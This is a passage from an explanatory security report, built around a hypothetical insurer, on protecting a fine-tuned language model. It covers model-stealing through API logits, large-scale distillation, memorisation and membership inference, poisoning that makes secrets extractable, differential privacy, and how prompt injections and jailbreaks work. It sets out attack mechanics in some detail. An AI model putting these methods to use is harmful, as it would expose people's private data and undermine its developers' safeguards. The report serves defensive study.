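Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their work requires and keeping complete descriptions in as few places as possible. OpenAI reportedly did this while developing its o1 model. According to Babel, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. Such rules slow research, because people can't help with problems they don't know about. Thiergart warned that the extreme form common in US government programmes would reduce the AI industry's productivity too much.

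The first two of the new levels mostly extend ordinary business security, which should be enough for the insurer because its training methods probably resemble those of many other companies. What the model has learned about fraud may need more protection. If claimants found out which details make it flag a letter as suspicious, they could leave those details out. The insurer should therefore keep the worked examples on fraud in a separate folder that only the people who write and check them can open.

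## Can outsiders copy the model by querying it?

Someone without access to the weight files can still send the model prompts and learn from its responses. Exact extraction uses the responses to calculate some of the model's actual weights. In commercial language models it has recovered only one layer, and a company can block it easily. Distillation trains another model on the answers. It is much harder to stop because it needs only those answers, and in 2026 several AI developers reported it on a very large scale.

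### Recovering a layer with linear algebra

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) calculated the last layer of two OpenAI models from the responses of the company's API (application programming interface), which customers' programs use to send prompts.

Before a language model chooses a token, most of its network condenses the prompt into a list of numbers, *h*. The length of this list is the model's hidden width. The last layer is a table of weights, *W*, with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives each token a score:

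*s* = *W* × *h*

The model then converts the scores into probabilities. There are many more scores than numbers in *h*. Meta's first Llama models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden widths from 4,096 to 8,192.

Every list of scores is a weighted sum of the columns of *W*, and *W* has only as many columns as the hidden width, so the scores can't vary freely. If the width were 2 and the vocabulary 3, each list would be a point in three-dimensional space, and all the points would lie on one plane. An attacker can send many different prompts and collect the lists. Once the attacker has as many lists as the hidden width, every later one is a combination of those already collected, so the number collected before this happens reveals the width.

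Rounding errors prevent the later lists from ever fitting exactly. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop. For a Pythia model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

The same calculation gives the attacker *W* × *G*, where *W* is the last layer and *G* is an unknown square table of numbers. A model with the last layer *W* × *G* and condensed lists *G*⁻¹ × *h* would produce the same scores as the original, so the attacker can't tell the two apart from the scores alone.

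No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's gave the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let users add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers added the same large bias, *B*, to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the token that was normally the likeliest. For a biased token *i* and that reference token *R*, subtracting the reported logarithms, *y*, gives the difference between the original scores:

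*s*(*i*) − *s*(*R*) = *y*(*i*) − *y*(*R*) − *B*

Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens this way takes 25,000 queries for each prompt.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also found the hidden widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800, but OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths. They did not extract the full layers of these versions, which they estimated would cost $2,000 and $8,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used nearly the same method and measured GPT-3.5 Turbo's width as 4,600 to 4,650. They put the true width at about 4,096 because errors in the data can only raise the result and developers usually pick powers of two.

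The last layer is a small part of a model. If the hypothetical insurer's model had a width of 5,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000, that layer would hold 500 million weights (5,000 × 100,000), or 1.7% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers before it. The insurer also has less to lose than OpenAI did, because anyone can already download the original version of that layer with the base model.

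### Closing the interface

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. The surest fix is to remove the bias setting, since Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that recovers the full scores without it. But honest developers use the setting to control the model's output. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would stop the attack and still let them block unwanted words. A milder option is to refuse requests that both use the bias setting and ask for probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

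An attacker can still recover a model's scores if the API hides the probabilities but keeps the bias setting. The attacker raises a token's bias step by step until the model picks that token, and the bias needed reveals the token's score. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per score. Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI appeared to rely on this inefficiency when it responded to Carlini and colleagues' attack. They warned that the attack needs far fewer queries once somebody has mapped the model's possible outputs and published the map.

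The insurer can avoid the trade-off because its employees need only text. It should turn off both features at the inference server, including for internal programs that don't use them. Scores can also leak information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) used the 20 highest scores to predict details that the question hadn't asked about, more accurately than chance.

### Copying behaviour by distillation

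To distill a model, someone sends it many prompts, saves the answers, and fine-tunes another model on the pairs. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes a security problem when a competitor does it without permission.

Outsiders can use prompts to collect a model's reasoning and evaluations as well as its answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek gave Anthropic's model Claude answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, in effect using it as a reward model for DeepSeek's training.

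In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying US models by querying them: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they claim that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies call this distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

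The companies allegedly sent their requests through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, and aggregators, which resell access to many models and strip out information about the user. They also used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around the ban on customers in China, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. When a developer blocked one route, their software switched to another.

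The agencies recommend three actions to US developers:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance.
2. Subtly change the answers that suspected copiers receive, so that the copies are worth less.
3. Share information with other developers, cloud providers and aggregators, because each sees only part of a campaign.

### How strong is the evidence?

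The developers' figures are more specific than the agencies'. In February 2026, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, it accused Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, in a letter to US officials that Bloomberg saw (Eastland, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*). Google reported an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries, according to the legal publication Lawfare. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

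Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, payment methods and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it hasn't published those records. The agencies' attribution section lists models and dates without supporting data, and some dates are puzzling. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. They may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

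Moonshot's Kimi K3 offers some public evidence. Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research published a statistical analysis showing that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that Claude's output was in the training data, but it doesn't prove that Moonshot ran a secret campaign to copy Claude by querying it, because people post Claude's answers all over the web and Moonshot could have collected them there. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers objected that the US government had shown no evidence for its claims about K3.

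None of the six accused companies immediately answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to Shepard (2026) in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the advisory as an attack on China's progress in AI. Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's letter in June, and the three companies accused in February hadn't replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

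Large-scale copying probably took place, since three competing developers reported it, but how much it contributed to the Chinese models is far less certain. Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it uses these findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Elon Musk also admitted in court that his US company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to an OpenAI announcement described in Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

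### What the defences achieve

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this is valuable training material because it shows how to reach an answer. Providers can hide the reasoning or show only a summary, but honest users then lose a way to check the answer, and the protection is incomplete. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that researchers recovered hidden reasoning from several commercial models. Townsend reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (October 2026) that researchers had moved reasoning traces between models, which could make distillation cheaper.

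Limiting each account's requests does little against a copier with thousands of accounts. The alleged Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June (Avcioglu, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model*). That works out to about 26 exchanges per account per day, roughly half of what one of the insurer's employees requests. A limit strict enough to stop the campaign would have blocked ordinary work first. Account limits are still useful because they force a copier to obtain more accounts, and each extra account is another chance to detect the copying.

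The provider therefore has to recognise accounts that belong together. Anthropic looked for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on the same prompt. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds round-the-clock use and sudden changes in identifying metadata, both from the advisory.

Anthropic says these methods exposed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges by the time of Anthropic's report, so detection came late even at a company with specialists working on the problem. Resellers make detection harder by mixing copying requests with those of genuine customers, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic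 published neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. An honest company that runs a large batch of similar documents overnight could easily be mistaken for one copying the model, and stricter identity checks inconvenience everyone.

Changing the answers is the most questionable of the agencies' recommendations. Providers can shorten the reasoning, vary the style or switch a suspect to a weaker model. This spoils some of the copier's data without revealing that the provider has noticed. But the agencies report that the Chinese companies test the quality of what they receive to spot such measures. In February, Anthropic was still developing safeguards of this kind and gave no figures on how well they worked.

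Secretly giving worse answers to suspected copiers harms users whom the provider suspects wrongly. A programmer who gets a weaker model may lose an afternoon, but a claimant who gets a deliberately poor answer about a deadline could lose a payment. An insurer shouldn't do this to customers. It can instead block a suspicious account and give its owner a way to complain.

### Proving that someone has copied

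Watermarks and fingerprints can't prevent copying, but they may help a company to prove it afterwards.

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in two before each token, and the provider slightly raises the scores of one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can check whether the text contains more tokens from the favoured half than chance would explain. A model trained on enough of this text may reproduce the pattern. The copier can weaken it by rewording the answers or mixing them with other data. The watermark also shifts the model away from the wording it would otherwise produce, and it is weak in text that allows few alternatives, such as claim numbers and standard clauses.

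A fingerprint identifies the model itself. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the limited space that contains a model's scores can serve as a fingerprint, because it differs between models and even between successive checkpoints of the same model. If a thief ran the insurer's stolen weights as a service and the service revealed enough scores, the insurer could recognise its own last layer. The thief could avoid a match by slightly fine-tuning that layer. A distilled copy wouldn't match either, because it has its own last layer.

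An outsider who can obtain the scores could also use this fingerprint to identify the insurer's base model, by comparing the scores with public models. This works if fine-tuning leaves the last layer unchanged, as it does with some adapters. Knowing the base model would help the outsider prepare hostile prompts, which is another reason to hide the scores.

The company could also plant an odd preference or a few invented facts in its own model and check whether a rival's model repeats them. Draganov and colleagues' poisoning experiments suggest that a preference can survive even complete rewording of the training data. But a planted answer reaches the copy only if the copier's questions trigger it, so honest customers might see it too.

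### When is copying a serious risk?

An outsider would first have to steal an employee's login to query the staff version of the insurer's model. Suppose copying the model takes 100,000 answers, the same as the number of worked examples the insurer used to fine-tune it. If the insurer capped each account at 500 answers a day, ten times normal use, collecting them through one account would take 200 days. An alert for accounts active all night would probably catch a careless thief much sooner.

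Stored answers are easier to steal than answers obtained by querying the model. The staff version produces 100,000 answers in less than half a working day, so anyone who can read the server's logs can collect that many without sending a query. The insurer should store as few answers as it can and restrict access to those it keeps.

A public chatbot is much more exposed. If anyone could open an account with just an email address, 2,000 fake accounts asking 50 questions each could collect the same amount in a day. Requiring a policy number makes fake accounts much harder to create, and restricting the chatbot to questions about the customer's own policy or claim limits what a copier can learn. People who haven't bought a policy yet can use a separate model without the insurer's fine-tuning.

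Even then, a competitor would gain little, because it could download the same base model and train it on its own claim letters, which would suit its business better. Copying is a serious risk for a company that sells its model's answers, since a copy could undercut it, and for one whose worked examples contain expert judgments that a rival couldn't easily buy. For both, the risk is greatest if strangers can ask the model large numbers of questions without restrictions on what they ask.

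The insurer's fraud checks are an exception because a fraudster doesn't need a good copy of the whole model. If the chatbot revealed whether a letter looked suspicious, he could submit a few thousand variations, train a small model to predict the verdict, and test drafts on it in private until one passed. The insurer should keep fraud scores from affecting anything customers can observe, including error messages and response times. Claimants will still learn whether the insurer pays or investigates, but only by filing a claim each time.

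## Can the model reveal its training data?

The invented insurer's customers could lose a lot if its model repeated what they wrote, even though a competitor might gain little by copying the model. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, and the probabilities they assign to tokens can reveal which records they were trained on. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on both kinds of leak, but it lowers a model's quality so much that most companies are better off keeping personal details out of the training data.

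### Recovering text word for word

A model has memorised a passage if someone can recover it from the model by any means, including by examining the weights. Extraction is the narrower case in which the model reproduces the passage in its answers. When a passage appears often enough in the training data, the model learns to predict each of its tokens with near certainty from the ones before it, which makes extraction possible.

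*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for memorized text from 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. The researchers took 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the other 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the whole book.

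The probability that a model generates a 50-token continuation exactly is the product of 50 separate token probabilities, so it is normally tiny. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce the whole continuation only 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). The researchers counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%.

Most of the models had memorised little of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, had memorised *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book almost completely. About 43% of the *Harry Potter* text was in passages that the model would continue correctly at least half the time, and the researchers recovered nearly the whole book from its first few words. They could extract less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by an author who sued Meta, with any model.

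Lucky guesses can't explain these results, because the researchers found only copyright notices and popular quotations when they tried the method on books published after Llama's training had ended.

On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, so a company that tests a random sample of its training data could easily miss the worst cases. If a law firm had reused one letter for hundreds of the invented insurer's claimants, the model might have memorised that letter even though the average over 2 million letters looked harmless. Model size also affects memorisation. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 memorised far less of the same book than the 70-billion-parameter version, and the insurer's model is between them in size.

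Training a chatbot to refuse such requests doesn't remove what it has memorised. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that commercial models with safeguards still output training text. Fine-tuning can also lead a model to reproduce memorised text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), models fine-tuned on an author's books reproduced 2.5 to 10.8 times as much of the test books by the same author. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) stresses that text recovered this way comes from earlier training, not the fine-tuning data. Someone who stole the insurer's checkpoint could therefore fine-tune it to extract the letters. The insurer's own fine-tuning might also make the letters easier to extract, so it should test for extraction again afterwards.

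### Names that the model never needed to learn

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied a case close to the insurer's. They fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. People's names appeared in the summaries but not in the plans, so the task didn't require the models to learn them. The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name, plus the name's first letter, and had it continue the text.

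A model with 1 billion parameters completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards. The count rose from 40 to 57 for a 3-billion-parameter model but fell from 83 to 48 for an 8-billion one. The hospital's records were private, so the correct answers before fine-tuning were presumably guesses at common names, and some of the later ones probably were too. The smallest model's 91 correct completions covered only 15 different names, the same number as before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can evidently leak names that appear only in a model's input, but this experiment doesn't show that it exposes many more people.

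How often a name appeared in the summaries explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model output it. Names in the document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger. This seems to conflict with other evidence that repetition matters a great deal. Repetition probably matters less for names because they can appear in many different sentences, while a repeated passage gives the model the same context every time.

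### Testing whether a record was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. An attacker who learned that a customer's letter was among the invented insurer's 2 million would know little more than that he once made a claim, but if they learned that it was among the worked examples on fraud, they would know that the insurer had suspected him.

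The simplest attack checks whether the model assigns the record an unusually high probability. But a model also assigns high probability to ordinary, predictable text, so better attacks compare the record's probability with the one from a reference model that didn't train on it. Researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that an attack scores a random training record above a random outside record. Guessing gives 0.5. For accusations about individual records, it is more useful to know how many training records an attack catches when it wrongly flags 1% of outside records.

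Researchers disagree about how well membership inference works on large models. Several early papers reported an AUC of about 0.8, but they had compared texts from before a model's training cutoff with later ones, so an attack could do well by recognising newer topics. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, removed this flaw by choosing the training texts at random. They trained over 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used one of the strongest known attacks. When a model had seen each text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7. For a small model, training twice on half the data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

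In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came closer to commercial practice. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters. From each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they added one to the training data, chosen by coin flip. They used the developer's original run, which had the same data without these insertions, as the reference.

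For documents seen once, the AUC was 0.767, but the attack caught only 3.8% of training documents at a 1% false-alarm rate. If one document in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99% of the documents it flagged would have been false alarms. A real attacker would do worse, because nobody outside the experiment would have such a perfect reference. The attack did better on some kinds of text, catching 52% of short posts from a question-and-answer site when each type of document had its own threshold.

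Collections are much easier to detect than single documents. With the perfect reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a set. With the public checkpoint from before that training stage, which any outsider could download, the same chance required 87 pairs. A lawyer with a hundred clients might therefore be able to show that the insurer had trained on their letters, using the public base model as the reference. He would also need similar letters that the insurer hadn't used, because training on some documents makes others like them more probable too. In the experiment, this effect on scientific papers left out of the training data was larger than the additional effect of including a paper.

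Banaei and colleagues also measured the effect of repetition. Each extra copy of a scientific paper in the training data raised its probability score by about the same amount, up to 32 copies. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of training papers detected rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight, though each figure rests on only about 100 pairs. Training on other data weakens this effect. Documents inserted early kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of that training stage. The later training that turned the model into an assistant removed little more, leaving 89% of the average effect.

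### Fine-tuning leaves a stronger trace

Fine-tuning usually makes several passes over a small dataset, so each record has more influence on the model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a simple attack that exploits this by comparing the fine-tuned model with its public base model. The attack uses only the tokens that the fine-tuned model still predicts wrongly. Training adjusts the model most strongly on these tokens, because the size of the adjustment depends on how far the correct token's probability is from 1. The attack divides the sum of the increases in the correct tokens' probabilities, relative to the base model, by the sum of the decreases. A high ratio suggests that the record was in the fine-tuning data.

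On a fully fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 10,000 training texts, the attack correctly identified 99.0% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of other texts. When the researchers trained only an adapter, it identified 17.6%. They tested only one adapter size, so other settings might leak more. In a test on another fully fine-tuned model, the attack identified 54.1% of the training texts after one pass through the training data and 90.2% after three.

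The sceptics are therefore right about a single pass over a huge corpus, but their results provide little evidence about fine-tuning. If the invented insurer trains once on its 2 million letters, each letter probably leaves a weak trace, while the 100,000 worked examples are much more exposed. All these attacks need the probabilities of individual tokens, so hiding those probabilities at the server stops outsiders from using the attacks directly, but it doesn't stop anyone who has a checkpoint. Poor membership inference also doesn't mean that extraction will fail, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two.

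### Planted records that expose other people's secrets

An attacker can make a training record far easier to extract by adding other records to the training data, without ever seeing the one he wants. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (June 2026), Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues placed 100 made-up secrets, such as social security and card numbers, in the training data of nine language models with 82 million to 13 billion parameters. The attacker knew the format of the target records and planted others in the same format with different numbers.

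The planted records raised the share of secrets that the models revealed with a probability above 50% from at most 1% to between 54% and 100%, depending on the model. (The paper's summary gives 86% as the maximum, which doesn't match its detailed results.) Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. Adapters didn't protect the secrets here, since all three models that used them revealed at least 98%.

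The test conditions helped the attacker. The models were trained for 20 passes over the data, and the attacker had to plant many separate records for each secret. The attacker also had a model of the same design for preparing those records, but so would anyone who identified the invented insurer's public base model. Limiting the number of letters per customer makes this attack more laborious, but removing account numbers before training is the better defence.

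### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much the presence of one record can change the result of training. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Call the training method *M* and the dataset *D*, and let *D*′ be the same dataset with one record added or removed. *S* is any set of possible models, such as all those that would output a certain claimant's diagnosis. The method is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every *S*:

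Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *S*] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less any one record can affect the model's output, and when ε and δ are both 0, the record has no effect. At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7, so if a model trained without the claimant's letter had a one-in-a-million chance of stating her diagnosis, including the letter could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million, plus δ. The δ term allows for a small failure of the limit and, according to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), should be well below one divided by the number of people in the data.

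The definition also limits membership inference. At ε = 2, any attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly identify at most about 7.4% of members (e² × 1%, leaving out δ). No later use or modification of the model can weaken the guarantee unless it involves the training data again. If the company trains on the same records again, the privacy losses add up.

### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training shows the model a batch of examples and computes the gradient, a list of numbers that says how to change each weight to reduce the error. It then adjusts the weights a little in that direction. The standard private method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), changes this step as follows:

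1. Pick a batch at random, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute a separate gradient, *g*, for each example.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length, *C*, by multiplying it by the smaller of 1 and *C*/‖*g*‖, where ‖*g*‖ is its length. An unusual letter that would have moved the weights a long way now moves them no further than *C* allows.
4. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × *C*, where σ is the noise setting. Because it is in proportion to *C*, it can hide the largest contribution that one example could make.
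5. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.
6. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total. The company chooses ε and δ in advance and must stop when the total reaches them.

Dividing by the batch size shrinks the noise, so private training works best with very large batches, which is a problem for a company with limited data. VaultGemma, a Google model trained privately, used batches of about 518,000 passages. If each letter were one passage, the invented insurer's entire collection would fill fewer than four such batches (arithmetic).

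Al Mamun and colleagues claim that their attack can get around DP-SGD. Their small test model never output the secret number directly when trained with DP-SGD, so they ranked possible numbers by how sharply the model's error rose when they altered a few digits. This put the secret number first in some runs, but those runs used so little noise that the study lists ε as infinite, meaning they had no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, the number was only among the top 100 candidates.

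That isn't surprising, because differential privacy protects each record whatever the others contain, so planting more records can't weaken the protection of a victim's single record. The loss of quality is more worrying. At ε = 10, the model's error on new text was 4.81, compared with 0.71 in the run with the least noise.

### Which unit does the guarantee protect?

The formula covers datasets that differ in one record. If *k* records differ, each one multiplies the bound by at most e^ε, so ε becomes *k*ε, and δ grows as well. At ε = 1, the bound for 250 planted records contains e^250, a number with 109 digits. Since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway, the bound guarantees nothing. An attempt to poison a privately trained model with 250 records may still fail, but differential privacy gives no reason to expect that it will.

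The same calculation applies to honest customers. If the invented insurer protects each letter at ε = 1, a customer who wrote 20 letters about one injury has a guarantee of only ε = 20. The factor is then e^20, or about 485 million, so the guarantee is useless in practice. Protecting each passage instead of each letter is weaker still, because a long letter may contain several passages.

The insurer should therefore apply the privacy guarantee to each customer rather than each letter. It would select customers at random, combine the gradients from each customer's letters, and clip the combined gradient once. The guarantee would then cover everything a customer wrote, but training would need more noise for the same amount of text because there are fewer customers than letters to average over. It still wouldn't cover what other people wrote about her, such as a witness's or doctor's description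 of her injury, because those records count as theirs.

### What private training costs

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each copy of a repeated sequence counts separately, and some documents could appear up to seven times. For a sequence that appears seven times, ε rises from 2 to 14, and the factor e^ε rises from about 7 to about 1.2 million (calculated here).

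These limits describe the worst case, and attackers may extract much less in practice. Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and found no continuation that matched the original, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorised a detectable amount.

Quality drops considerably. VaultGemma scored 51.8% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 71.3% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On general-knowledge questions it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8%. Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap, but the developers say VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The drop in general knowledge is expected because a method that stops a model from learning what only a few documents contain also stops it from learning rare facts.

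A company can apply DP-SGD to fine-tuning alone, which protects its own examples but not the base model's training data. The gap in quality from non-private fine-tuning is still substantial, according to Wu (2026), but two methods offer useful, if modest, improvements. Wu's *DP-SelFT* narrows the gap by updating only selected parts of the model. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adjusts the clipping and noise during training, and reports an average gain of 5.6% on practical tasks with the same privacy guarantee.

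In the hospital experiment, private fine-tuning with ε between 2 and 8 cut one measure of leaked names by over 60%, more than any other method Szep and colleagues tried. But the training was unstable, and results varied widely from run to run. Training the finished model to prefer text with the names masked gave more consistent results, though without any privacy guarantee.

### Cheaper ways to keep secrets out

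Removing duplicates takes the least effort. The rise from 6% to 79% between one copy and eight suggests that it does much to protect repeated passages. The insurer would also have to look for near-copies, such as replies that quote an earlier letter in full. It should also limit the number of passes over the data, since a second pass shows the model every letter again. The hospital results suggest that these steps won't reliably protect names that recur in different letters.

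Removing identifiers from the training data is a more direct protection. Software can find account numbers and postcodes by their format, but names have no fixed format, so the hospital team combined search rules, a language model and manual checks. Some identifiers will always be missed. If each of the 2 million letters contained five identifiers and the insurer removed 99% of them, 100,000 of the 10 million would remain. A letter can also identify its writer without naming her, for instance by mentioning a rare injury in a small village. Even so, removing identifiers makes most extracted passages much less harmful, and it reduces the model's quality far less than differential privacy does.

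Separate adapters suit a company that serves a limited number of business clients. The company trains one adapter on each client's data, and the server loads only the requesting client's adapter. Client A's records can't come out in client B's answers unless the server loads the wrong adapter, and poisoned data from B can't expose A's secrets. Adapters for 200 corporate clients at 250 MB each would take up 50 GB. The method doesn't protect people within one client's data from each other, and it makes no sense for hundreds of thousands of private customers with a few letters each.

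Facts about individual people are nearly always better stored in a database than in the model's weights. Weights can't hold different permissions for different users, so anything the model has memorised is potentially available to everyone who can query it. Removing one person's details from the weights with certainty requires retraining the model without them. With a database, the company can refuse or log a request, and correct or delete a record, within seconds. When an employee asks about a claim, the application checks that she is allowed to see it and adds the record to the prompt for that one answer. This requires an extra lookup, a longer prompt and an access check outside the model.

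The insurer can then train the model on how to read a claim and write a clear reply, and leave out who the claimant was and what the company paid. The training would still need letters and worked examples, with duplicates and identifiers removed. Differential privacy becomes worth its drawbacks if the model has to learn from the details that identify people, as it may with the fraud examples. In that case the insurer could train a separate, smaller model on those examples with differential privacy, so that the added noise doesn't make the model that writes the letters worse.

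## How far can training and filters make a model resist hostile prompts?

A model that has memorised nothing private can still do harm if a hostile prompt takes control of its answers. Defences improved a great deal in 2026. One training method cut the success rate of a strong prompt-injection attack on a 27-billion-parameter model from 81.3% to 8.8%, and a new set of filters made serious jailbreaks of a commercial model rare. But 8.8% is far too high for a model that proposes payments. A company can also lose some of its protection when it next fine-tunes the model.

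### Why a model can't tell an instruction from a letter

Database software can receive a command and its data separately, so that nothing in the data runs as a command. Language models lack this separation. The invented insurer's application may keep the developer's system prompt, the employee's request and the claim letter in separate fields, but a software library then joins them into one string, with markers in between, and the model processes every token with the same weights. The model gives the system prompt more authority than the letter only as far as it has been trained to.

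A well-written library keeps outside text from containing the real markers. An attacker can still imitate them, or write a fake answer followed by a new request, to make the letter look like further turns of the conversation.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a forbidden request so that the model's training to help outweighs its training to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is honest, and the attacker's instructions are in material the model reads, such as a claim letter. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats both as cases in which a lower-priority instruction overrides a higher-priority one. They need different defences because a model can learn to ignore every instruction in a claim letter but has to do most of what users ask. It can therefore resist jailbreaks only by judging each request.

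### Training against the worst attack

Adversarial training searches for attacks that work on the current model and trains the model to withstand them. In mathematical terms, it looks for the weights θ that achieve:

min over θ of E[ max over *a* in *A* of *L*(θ, *a*(*x*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the answer the model should give, *A* is the set of attacks the defender considers, *L* is the loss, and E is the average over the training examples. The inner part finds the attack that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The search then has to start again, because the attacks it found were chosen for the old weights.

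Researchers developed this method for image classifiers, where the search is fairly easy because pixels can change by tiny amounts and the gradient shows which way to change all of them at once. Text is harder to search because a token can't change slightly, so the gradient gives only a rough hint of where to look. As with guessing a backdoor's trigger, there are far too many possible strings to try them all. *A* is also harder to define for text. For images, the defender can limit each pixel's change to an amount nobody would notice, but no similar limit covers everything a claimant might write.

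Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *SecPO* that the fastest gradient-based attacks on text take about one GPU-minute per example. They also tend to produce unreadable strings that a simple filter can catch. The researchers therefore had one commercial model write injections in ordinary language and another score how well they worked. For each training example, the first model proposed eight versions in each of 30 rounds, and the model being trained learned from the best of the 240. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, and also incurred fees for the commercial models.

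### Attacking the activations instead of the text

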